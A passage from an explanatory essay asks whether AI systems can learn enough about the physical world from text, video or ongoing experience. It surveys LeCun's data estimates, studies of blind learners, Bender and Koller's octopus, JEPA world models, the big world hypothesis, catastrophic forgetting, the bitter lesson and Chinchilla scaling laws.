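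The totals also depend heavily on the assumptions. In an earlier version, summarised by Le (2025) in *Model Distillation*, LeCun assumed ten bytes a second per fibre and a smaller body of text, which gave the child 50 times as much data as the text. With the newer figures, she has only 1.3 to 1.9 times as much. Other estimates of the optic nerves' capacity range from about one million to ten million bits a second, which would give her only 7 to 72 terabytes. LeCun's conclusion has to rest on the claim about content, because the comparison of sizes could favour either the child or the text.

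### How much of the input is information?

Much of what reaches the eye is repetition. By LeCun's figures, a child who watches a pan of water for a minute receives 120 megabytes of visual data, nearly all of it repeating the same image. Text repeats itself too, but a page usually contains more that the reader could not have guessed. Comparing raw bytes therefore overstates how much information vision provides relative to text.

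LeCun replies, in Le's summary, that this kind of learning needs redundancy. A system that learns by predicting hidden parts of its input can succeed only if the visible parts carry some information about the hidden ones. If a jug hides half a kettle, the visible half is a good guide to the rest, and a learner that repeatedly predicts the hidden half correctly has learned something about the shapes of kettles. It would learn nothing from pure noise, which has no redundancy. This is a good reason to value redundant data, but the byte count still overstates how much they teach, because the thousandth view of the same kettle teaches less than the first.

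A more radical objection starts from what people do with all this input. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typing carries about ten bits a second. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in very different activities. At that rate, everything a child does in her first 16,000 waking hours comes to about 72 megabytes, which by LeCun's estimate is as much as the optic nerves deliver in 36 seconds.

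The low estimate of how much information people act on limits how much human-like behaviour a machine has to produce each second. It leaves open how much video or other experience the machine needs first, because a low output does not imply that learning needed little input. Choosing which of two mushrooms to cook conveys a single bit, but the cook may have needed years of looking at mushrooms to choose correctly. The estimate also measures choices between alternatives, and leaves out most of the small corrections a person makes to keep hold of a wet plate.

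### Learning without sight

People blind from birth provide a better test, since they receive none of the 115 terabytes. They still learn to speak, and they learn what sighted people mean by visual words. In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl named Kelli. When they told her to "look up", she reached upwards, while blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads. For her, looking meant exploring by hand, but she also understood that other people could look at things from a distance.

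Blind adults know a good deal about how things look. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted adults about the appearance of animals. The two groups largely agreed about size and shape but agreed much less about colour. If blind people learned appearances by memorising descriptions, we would expect more agreement about colour, because it is the easiest of the three to put into a word. Kim and colleagues suggest that blind people instead infer much of what they know about an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird, for example, can work out that it has feathers without being told.

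These findings are strong evidence against any argument that rests on the volume of visual data. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's broader claim, because a blind child still has hands and ears, bumps into tables, and talks with people who react to what she does. The findings show that language and inference can replace one very large source of experience, at least for a learner who has others.

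### The octopus and the bear

The first language models learned only from text, and some philosophers and linguists argue that no amount of text could make up for the lack of other sources. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this difficulty, which he called the symbol grounding problem, to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, so the reader never gets from the symbols to the things they stand for.

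Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied it to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguish form, the observable part of language such as marks on a page, from meaning, the relation between those forms and what people use them to communicate. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict how one person will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in the second person's place.

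Small talk goes well. Then the islander says she has built a coconut catapult and asks how to improve it. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, so it can only imitate the replies it has seen to similar messages. Finally a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, but the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. They compare it to a system that has seen only the text of computer programs, without any inputs or outputs, and must say what a program does when it runs.

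The example now looks wrong as a prediction about behaviour, because any current chatbot will give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The chatbot may do better only because it has read more than the octopus, which overheard just two people, and because people with real experience of bears wrote what it read. Even so, text passes on enough of their experience to be useful in an emergency. The remaining claim is about whether the chatbot understands its own advice.

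Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill answered that claim in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), arguing that a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. Nobody can point at a prime number or at justice, yet people understand both words through their connections with others. A model that has learned those connections would have part of the understanding people have, even if it can't pick out a coconut. Harnad could reply that some concepts must connect to things in the world, or the network would fit many different worlds equally well.

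Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave models trained on text a few examples of how direction words such as "left" apply in a small grid world. The largest models could then apply related words they had not seen used there. This suggests that the models had already learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to connect the words to the grid.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered this activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. The network had learned to represent the board without being shown it. But the moves in Othello fully determine what is on the board's 64 squares, whereas recipes convey the feel of bread dough incompletely. How much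 of the world a model can recover from text depends on how much evidence of it the text contains.

Bender and Koller's claim also covered only training on form. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with something outside it, such as pictures, or from programs paired with their results. Both kinds of data are now common in training.

### Predicting without drawing every pixel

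LeCun wants such outside data to come first, and wants machines to use them to build a world model, an internal model that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to actions. He objects to predicting video pixel by pixel, as he also did with Goldfeder, because some details are unpredictable, such as exactly where each bubble will break in a boiling pan. If a drop of fat is equally likely to land ten centimetres to the left or to the right, a network penalised by the square of its error does best by predicting the middle, where the drop never lands. Video generators avoid this by picking one possible future, but they still must use capacity to draw the bubbles.

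In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, as an alternative. As set out in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), an encoder *E* first turns what the camera sees at one moment, *o*ₖ, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A predictor *P* takes this embedding together with a coded description *g* of an action *a*ₖ, such as turning down the heat, and outputs a guess at the next embedding. The encoder then processes what the camera actually saw next, and training adjusts the networks to make this quantity small on average:

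‖*P*(*E*(*o*ₖ), *g*(*a*ₖ)) − *E*(*o*ₖ₊₁)‖² + λ*R*(*E*).

The first part is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual embedding. The model never has to generate an image, so the encoder can leave out the bubbles and keep the level of the milk. But the encoder could also reduce the distance to zero by giving every scene the same embedding, which would then carry no information about the scene. This failure is known as collapse. The second part, *R*, prevents it by penalising embeddings that fail to spread out, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

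To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, such as a pan of hot milk that has not boiled over. It then runs the predictor on many sequences of actions, feeding each predicted embedding back in to get the next, and chooses the sequence that ends closest to the goal.

This saves a lot of computation. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned from video, and a version also trained on actions could plan a robot arm's movements. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), it needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable method that generated pixels needed about four minutes. Even 16 seconds is too slow for tasks that need quick reactions.

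Training has been another difficulty. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* calls it notoriously fragile, even though the idea is simple. The journal reports that LeWorldModel, a later system by LeCun, Lucas Maes and others, trains stably from raw pixels with only two penalty terms. It has about 15 million weights, very few by current standards, and plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pretrained models.

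### What watching cannot teach

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a preprint by Randall Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku, sets a limit on this programme. It considers a boat that picks a heading while a hidden current pushes it. The preprint proves that a world model trained only on what actually happened cannot by itself determine where the boat would have ended up on a different heading in the same current, however much data the model has.

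Suppose that on either heading the boat is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1 kilometre downstream. In one world, a current that carries it 0.2 kilometres on the first heading would also have carried it 0.2 on the second. In another, the same current would have carried it 0.8 on the second. Each trip uses only one heading, so the records from the two worlds look exactly alike.

One solution is to assume that the engine and the current push the boat as separate forces. Over a short time, changing the heading would then move the boat by nearly the same amount whatever the current is. One can therefore estimate where the boat would have finished on the other heading by adding the difference between the model's predictions for the two headings to the boat's actual final position. Suppose the model predicted 10 metres east for the first heading and 10 metres north for the second,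 and the boat, on the first heading, finished 12 metres east and 3 metres south. The current must have added 2 metres east and 3 south, so on the second heading the boat would have finished about 2 metres east and 7 north.

In four simulated environments, the model explained 38–46% of the variation in the true alternative outcomes before this correction and 86–96% after it, without any retraining. In 35–69% of cases, the correction also found an action that would have reached the goal, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had a perfect model of the simulator but no information about what had happened. The correction fails when the assumption is false, for example if a worn motor delivers only part of the power requested, because the disturbance then changes the effect of the action itself.

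So more video would not be enough to answer this kind of question, even with LeCun's preferred design. The learner also needs a suitable inductive bias, as does a person wondering whether a lower heat would have saved the sauce. The result gives no reason to think that people have an advantage here that engineers cannot build into a machine.

AMI Labs has yet to show that the approach works at scale. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, but in June it had no product and about a dozen staff, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). AMI Labs promises to publish its work openly, and the visible results so far are research papers by LeCun and his collaborators, some of whom are at universities and Meta. Tech Times also covered a benchmark posted in May from LeCun's circle, on which current world models proved brittle. In late November, Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026)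 described JEPA systems as still mainly at the research stage.

### Has video taught machines physics?

Leading AI models now train on images, audio and video as well as text, so LeCun's claim about text alone no longer covers them. He still objects that most of them learn by generating their data piece by piece, which AMI Labs says does not work well for unpredictable sensor data. It is hard for outsiders to tell from test scores whether the added video has improved the models' grasp of physics, because companies usually change the data, the size of the model and the later training all at once.

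A 2025 experiment by Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues at Meta isolates the effect better. Using a method from research on infants, they showed models pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. They checked which video produced the larger prediction error. V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, identified the impossible videos far more often than chance, and even a version trained on a single week of video beat chance. Models that predicted pixels, and multimodal language models that answered in words, did little better than guessing. The results are evidence that a machine can learn some physics by watching, and that how well it learns depends on how it predicts.

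The success did not carry over easily to harder scenes. Later in 2025, Florian Bordes, Garrido and colleagues published IntPhys 2, a similar test with more complex and realistic settings. Most of the models they tested performed at chance, while people were nearly perfect. Those models are now more than a year old, so the result is better evidence of how narrow the first success was than of what the best systems can do today.

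Systems that generate video have become harder to dismiss. Odyssey, a Californian company, trained its Odyssey-3 model on internet video, recordings of computer games with the players' key presses, and physics simulations. According to company figures reported by Inc. Russia in October 2026, the model averaged 63.37 over four runs of Physics-IQ Verified, which tests how well generated video follows the physics of fluids, solids, light, magnetism and heat. The company's headline figure of 66.1 came from a single run in which a selection method chose one of eight videos for each task. Odyssey also says that a controller trained on about two hours of one game could play another without further training. Since the training data included simulators with the physics already built in, these results cannot show how much the model learned from video of the real world.

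LeCun's design and video generation may also be less opposed than he suggests. PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, first predicts a change in an internal representation and then reconstructs a video from it. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), this lets researchers check its predictions against what really happens. A JEPA system doesn't generate images, so its users can't make that check and need another way to tell whether the encoder has discarded the bubbles or the milk.

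## The case that no fixed dataset is enough

Video gives a machine much that text leaves out, but a fixed collection of videos can't show what changes after training starts. In a kitchen, for example, the gas company may replace a burner, a guest may develop a nut allergy, or somebody may put the salt back on a different shelf. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that no collection could prepare a machine for every such change, so a capable machine would have to keep learning for as long as anyone uses it.

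### A world bigger than the learner

The big world hypothesis of Khurram Javed and Sutton (2024) is that in many problems, an agent (anything that perceives and acts) is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. It can neither perceive the environment's full state nor store the right action for every state, so it has to approximate. For example, a kitchen with 100 things, each of which could be in any of ten places, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no memory could store an action for each arrangement.

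A learner with too little memory does better if it keeps adjusting, even when the world follows a fixed pattern. Suppose a kitchen is at 10°C all winter and 30°C all summer, and a learner predicting its temperature can store only one number. If the number can never change, the best compromise is 20, which is wrong by ten degrees every day. A learner that moves its number towards each day's reading will soon be close to 10 in winter and 30 in summer, and will be badly wrong only briefly after the season changes.

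A bigger learner could store both temperatures and a calendar, and would not need to adjust, but Javed and Sutton expect the world to grow along with the learners. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) sets out the reasons. More computing power allows sharper sensors, whose data are harder to predict. A smartphone camera can already produce more data in a week than OpenAI used to train its 2020 language model GPT-3. More computing power also fills the world with more capable agents, which a learner has to take into account. A simulation of a Go game can treat a beginner's moves as almost random, but if the opponent is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, the simulation has to include a model of AlphaZero.

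This reasoning is most convincing for contests, markets and other situations where the main difficulty is predicting what other agents will do. Frying an egg doesn't get harder when computers improve, and someone with a sharper camera doesn't have to predict every pixel. Like Landgrebe and Smith's argument, the hypothesis applies to people too, so it is a reason to expect trouble for machines that stop learning rather than for machines in general.

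### An agent inside a grid

Earlier attempts to make the hypothesis precise simply assumed a limit on the agent. For instance, *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that an agent should minimise its average error over an endless future, subject to a cap on its capacity. An engineer could raise such a cap by buying more memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues instead derive the limit from the fact that an agent is part of its world.

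Their example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white squares. At each step, the same rule sets every square's colour based on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns on this grid can carry out any computation, so a large enough pattern could be an agent. Some of its squares would receive input, some would produce output, and the rest would serve as memory. However large the pattern is, it covers only a finite part of the grid, so there will be some behaviour it has too little memory to produce.

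Lewandowski and colleagues then define a goal for the agent, which they call interactivity. Let *b* be the record of everything the agent will perceive and do over the next *T* steps. *K*(*b*) is the length of the shortest program that would print this record, and *K*(*b* | past) is the length of the shortest program that would print it with access to the record of the agent's past. Interactivity is the difference:

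*I* = *K*(*b*) − *K*(*b* | past).

An agent that repeats one action in an unchanging place scores almost nothing, because both programs are short. So does an agent that acts at random, because both programs are long and the past is no help. To score highly, an agent has to behave in complex ways that build on its experience.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. No program can compute *K* in general, so for the second result they use prediction errors instead. They measure how much smaller the agent's errors are if it keeps learning than if it stops now, so an agent that stops learning scores zero by definition. The proof therefore shows that some goal requires an agent to never stop learning, but it doesn't show that cooking dinner or running a company does. Lewandowski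 and colleagues acknowledge that the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt is speculative.

Their experiment is more informative about present methods. They trained networks to produce sequences of actions that a simple predictor could learn but had not yet learned. The only thing to observe was the networks' own actions. Networks with a standard kind of nonlinear layer eventually failed at this, and their actions lost all predictable structure. Purely linear networks, which can represent far fewer patterns, continued to produce learnable sequences and did better with more layers. The task was artificial, so the result is weak evidence about large language models, but other experiments have also found that standard networks learn poorly over long periods.

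### Why networks forget

Continual learning means learning after deployment without losing earlier knowledge. Language models mostly don't do this, because developers freeze the weights before release. That is largely why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the scale developed by Hendrycks and colleagues. Developers could keep training the model, but new training tends to damage old knowledge. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989, and it is now usually called catastrophic forgetting.

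Training on new data can make a model worse at what it learned earlier. Suppose a model with two weights predicts how many minutes a litre of water takes to boil. Its prediction is *w* on a gas hob and *w* + *v* on an induction hob. After training on gas hobs, *w* = 4 and *v* = 0. The model then trains only on induction hobs, where the water boils in two minutes, so its prediction is two minutes too high. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so the training algorithm lowers both equally, to *w* = 3 and *v* = −1. The prediction for induction is now correct, but the prediction for gas has dropped from four minutes to three.

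The model could have held both facts, since *w* = 4 and *v* = −2 would have fitted both hobs. It lost the old one because the new examples didn't penalise mistakes about gas. In a large network most weights serve many purposes, so the damage can spread widely. Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents much of it, but developers have to keep the old data and pay to train on them again.

Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. In one set of results, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network. The networks kept their ability to learn when the researchers regularly reset a few little-used units.

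Most AI systems of 2025 and 2026 avoid these problems by keeping their weights fixed during use. Developers instead put new information in the context, the text the model reads before it answers. A model that has just read about a guest's nut allergy can plan a safe dinner without any change to its weights. But models don't use long contexts reliably. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and asked questions that shared few words with it. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the models tested lost more than half of their short-text score there.

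A model can also keep notes from one task to the next. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tried this on a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10% to 99% once it had saved a short program that searches for the answer. The notes helped so much because one method solves every such puzzle and is easy to write down. A baker's sense of when dough is ready would be much harder to write down.

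Changes to the weights could in principle also store that kind of knowledge, and researchers have found ways to limit the damage. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts, then tested it on questions about other things. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary training and by 71% after a popular method that trains only a small add-on. It fell by 11% when they changed only the few memory slots most specific to the new facts.

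Newer models have replaced the ones in these three studies, so the figures are more useful for comparing the methods than for judging what the best systems can do today. The studies do show that a model with frozen weights can still learn something in use. It is less clear whether any of these methods would let a model build skill from a month of experience, as a person does after starting work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

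### Learning from consequences

In "The Era of Experience", Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argue that machines should get most of their knowledge from their own experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, describes the essay as an excerpt from a forthcoming MIT Press book. The agents they propose would learn over a lifetime rather than in short, separate conversations, and would act on their surroundings directly as well as through dialogue. Their rewards would depend on the consequences of their actions. At present, a human rater may approve a cake recipe that nobody has baked, but these agents would learn from whether people enjoyed the cake. They could also plan in terms that no person uses.

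Silver and Sutton argue that a machine that only imitates people will repeat their mistakes. If it had learned from the writings of a thousand years ago, it might explain the motion of the planets as people did then, and it could discover the error only through observation and experiment. They cite DeepMind's AlphaProof as an example of what experience can add. It started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, with a program checking each step.

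Silver and Sutton believe that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a good enough foundation for superhuman agents. This fits Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised around a billion dollars in seed funding, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), a post on a personal website.

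Experience on that scale is much harder to get in a kitchen. If a robot needed an hour to cook each dinner, 100 million dinners would take it more than 11,000 years, though ten thousand robots could do it in a little over a year. Jeen similarly observes that reinforcement learning has far surpassed people where new data are easy to simulate, but that data for many of society's problems are harder to simulate.

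He also tested how well an agent could perform without any earlier data, by having one control the heating and ventilation of three simulated buildings. For the first three hours, it chose the actions whose results it was least able to predict, to learn as much as possible. Over a year, carbon dioxide emissions were 31% lower than with a conventional rule-based controller in one building, but about 9% and 1% higher in the other two. An agent can therefore learn a narrow job quickly from its own experience, though simple rules may still do it better.

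### Theories ahead of the data

People can't tell from experience alone which parts of it matter. Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that people solve this problem by forming a theory before they have the data to support it. They then use the theory to choose experiments, which produce the data. Felin and Holweg call a belief that goes beyond the evidence, or against it, a "data-belief asymmetry". In their view, AI cannot form such beliefs because it predicts from past data.

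Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte concluded that a flying machine was impossible, because no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and the heaviest ones struggle to take off. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist of the time, said he had not "the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a flying accident in 1896. In 1903, after Samuel Langley's machine had failed in public, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

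LeConte had compared birds' weights, while the Wright brothers studied how birds position their wings in a turn. They divided the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering, and worked on each separately. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested wings of various shapes, and found that Lilienthal's figures had overestimated lift. No archive contained the measurements they needed, and without a theory of flight they would not have known which measurements to make.

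Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case in which an apparently deluded belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell beforehand which beliefs are ahead of their time and which are wrong. Plenty of people have ignored the evidence and failed, and we rarely hear about them. The Wrights also didn't need to ignore the evidence to justify trying, because an experiment can be worth doing even if it will probably fail, as long as it is cheap and success would be valuable enough. A gambler who knows the odds might pay £1 for a 1% chance of £1,000 without believing that he will win.

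A machine can make that kind of choice too. Jeen's heating agent created its own data by exploring where its predictions were worst. AlphaGo, after practising against itself, beat Lee Sedol with the help of a move that it estimated a human would choose only once in 10,000 games. Felin and Holweg's claim that a language model cannot solve new problems is about the models of early 2024 and training by imitation. It is a much weaker objection to a system that acts and learns from the results. But Jeen chose what his agent would measure, and the rules of Go defined the moves available to AlphaGo, whereas the Wrights had to work out for themselves that the shape of a wing mattered more than the weight of a bird.

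### Does competence require a model of the world?

The Wrights' theory was a world model, since it predicted what would happen if they changed a wing. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a broad class of agents must have one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a world model, because the world is its own best model and an agent can look and react.

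Their agent receives goals made up of as many as *n* steps, such as finding the pan, lighting the hob and melting the butter. Its chance of achieving any of these goals must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let *P* be the true probability that an action in a given situation has a particular result. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out an estimate *P̂* with an error of at most

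|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a burner lights on 70% of tries. The agent must choose one of two goals for the next 100 tries, either that the burner lights at most *k* times or that it lights more. If *k* is 50, a competent agent will choose "more than", and if *k* is 90 it will choose "at most". Its choice will switch when *k* is close to 70, which reveals the probability. The agent may never have represented that number explicitly, but it could not choose well without the information.

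The bound gets tighter as the goals get longer. If *P* is one half and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.011 for goals of 5,001 steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities. They also trained agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

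Optimists can take the theorem as good news, because a system trained to achieve enough different goals will acquire a world model even if nobody designs one into it. The training goals may even be simple, since the proof uses only a small set of either-or choices. Sceptics can reply that a general agent is then at least as hard to build as an accurate model of the world, a point Richens and colleagues also make. They add that where such a model is out of reach, an agent will have to learn some things as it goes along, at whatever speed its surroundings allow.

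The theorem doesn't settle which of these views is right, because it assumes a finite world whose rules never change and whose state the agent can see in full. Under the big world hypothesis, real agents do not live in such a world. The bound also allows large errors about rare events, relative to their probability. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, goals of 51 steps and the same δ, the error could be almost seven times the probability. An agent could therefore be competent at most things and still not know that a glass lid occasionally shatters.

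Good performance on a familiar test also doesn't prove that a system has a coherent world model. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested networks trained on games, logic puzzles and navigation. The networks did well on existing tests of their world models, but stricter tests revealed much less coherence, according to the paper's abstract as reproduced by We Count, a Canadian project on inclusive AI. Such networks can fail when the task changes slightly. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires competence across many goals.

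### How much of the world is enough?

A learner doesn't need to model everything. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) considers how to build a simulated world for testing a simple robot. The simulation has to include only what makes a difference to the robot's actions, in just enough detail. It doesn't need to simulate the quantum physics of the whole planet, because the robot will never visit most of it and cannot detect quantum effects. If two simulations give every outcome the same probability for every sequence of actions, no agent can tell them apart, however intelligent it is.

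This makes large numbers like 10¹⁰⁰ much less persuasive. Someone making an omelette needs to know where the pan, the eggs and the butter are, and three things in ten possible places have only 1,000 arrangements. The cook can ignore the cinnamon, but she has to know that she can, and LeConte's mistake about birds shows how hard it can be to tell what is relevant. What is relevant also depends on the task. A jar of ground almonds doesn't matter until she cooks for someone who is allergic to them. A machine that had to do everything people do would therefore need to model much more than any single task requires. But people do all this with brains of limited size, so the relevant part of the world cannot be too big for every possible learner.

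Some researchers expect simulators to cover more and more of the world. Jeen contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024). They observed that the internal representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow, and suggested that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, Jeen reasons, agents might train in increasingly rich learned simulators and transfer their skills directly to the real world. He leaves open which hypothesis is right, but expects the world to remain "big" in the short run and probably to get smaller in the long run.

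Similar representations are weak evidence for this, because models trained on much the same internet could converge on the same mistakes. Two models can also represent a pan of milk similarly without being able to predict what happens when someone turns up the heat. But a simulator doesn't have to match the real world exactly if it trains the learner to adjust. In 2019 OpenAI trained a neural network entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, while constantly varying the size of the cube, the friction and other physical details. The network had a memory, so it could infer the properties of the hand and cube during each attempt. The real hand completed about 60% of attempts that needed 15 turns, and 20% of the hardest, which needed 26. The network's weights stayed fixed during these attempts, so it had learned in simulation how to adjust to a hand it had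 never used, though not reliably.

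## The case that more data, compute and practice will close the gap

OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube, because nobody had recorded enough real hands turning real cubes. Optimists expect computation to make up for missing examples in many tasks that machines still do badly. They have several separate reasons, and not all of these optimists are enthusiastic about language models.

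### General methods and cheap computation

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, found a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helped at first. Then progress levelled off, and a more general method that used far more computation overtook the approach they preferred, which is why Sutton calls the lesson bitter.

The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of chess complained that people did not play that way. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge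 and more computation. In vision, engineers used to write detectors for edges and simple shapes. Modern networks learn which features to detect and keep only a few general assumptions, such as that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Adding knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a program on a computer of fixed power, but over a few years computers become more powerful. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplied together, these give 11.25-fold growth a year, which the report rounds down to tenfold. If that continued, a method that benefits from computation would effectively have a thousand times as much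 after three years, while a hand-written list of chess openings would not improve.

But winning those contests took more than computation. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic problem, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from learning which possibilities to ignore. All four of Sutton's examples also had a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correct transcript, which much everyday work lacks.

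The lesson also raises a difficulty for language models, because Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A network trained on human text contains a lot of what people have discovered.

### Other people's experience

LeCun's 115 terabytes cover what one child happened to see, whereas text records what billions of people tried and noticed. A model trained on text can start from what they learned without repeating their experience, just as a person can learn that death caps are poisonous by reading about people who ate them. A 300-word bread recipe may be the result of years of failed loaves.

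Genewein and colleagues compare progress in machines to cultural evolution. They note that human genes have changed slowly, and they attribute much of the recent growth in people's abilities to the textbooks, tools and theories that each generation left to the next. They think machines can improve in the same way, by building on anything reusable that saves later effort, including proofs and programs that machines write themselves.

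They also describe the main objection, which comes from one of them, Alexander Lerchner. People formed concepts such as force by observing and testing the physical world over a very long time. A model that takes those concepts from text may be able to recombine them but not form new ones, a limit they call the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern model trained on as many tokens as today's models, all from before Newton, and think it highly improbable that it would arrive at general relativity without calculus or universal gravitation to build on. But no single person of that time would have got there either, so the example is better evidence that old text lacks something than that machines do.

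### What prediction forces a model to learn

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that predicting text well enough requires understanding whatever produced it. His example was a detective novel cut off just before the detective names the culprit. To predict the name, a model would have to follow the plot and the clues.

The same reasoning applies to simpler patterns, such as addition. Suppose the training text contains thousands of sums like 347 + 585 = 932. A network that only memorised them would fail on any new sum, which a network that had learned to add would get right. Memorising everything is also impossible, because a well-balanced training run has about 20 tokens for each weight in the network.

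If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, a good code can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so better predictions let the text fit in a smaller file. A rule such as addition takes far less space than a list of all its results. Genewein and colleagues therefore describe pretraining as a rough, resource-limited form of ideal compression, which they see as some reason to think present methods could achieve a lot.

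Scaling laws describe how fast prediction improves. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*L* is the average penalty per token, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the penalty that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty added by the model's limited size, and the third is the penalty added by limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

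Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which makes the second term 0.083, the third 0.163, and *L* about 1.94. If both the model and the data were ten times larger, the two terms would fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and *L* would be about 1.81. Computation grows with *N* times *D*, so a hundred times as much computation halves the avoidable part of the penalty. Other researchers have since re-estimated the constants, so these figures illustrate the shape of the curve, not the performance of current models. Genewein and colleagues say such curves have predicted the performance of larger models in the same family remarkably well, though they have failed in some other settings.

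A low average penalty can hide ignorance of rare things. Suppose a model's ignorance of shattering glass lids adds 5 to the penalty on one token in a million. That raises the average by only 0.000005, which is too little to notice, even though the ignorance might matter to a cook. An article on the economics site Econlib describes Joshua Gans's economic model, in which scaling improves average quality but leaves errors unevenly distributed, and users tend to run into them where they most need help.

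### How much text is left

The formula also shows why data matter. Adding weights without adding data shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the third unchanged. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model could not reach a loss below 1.85.

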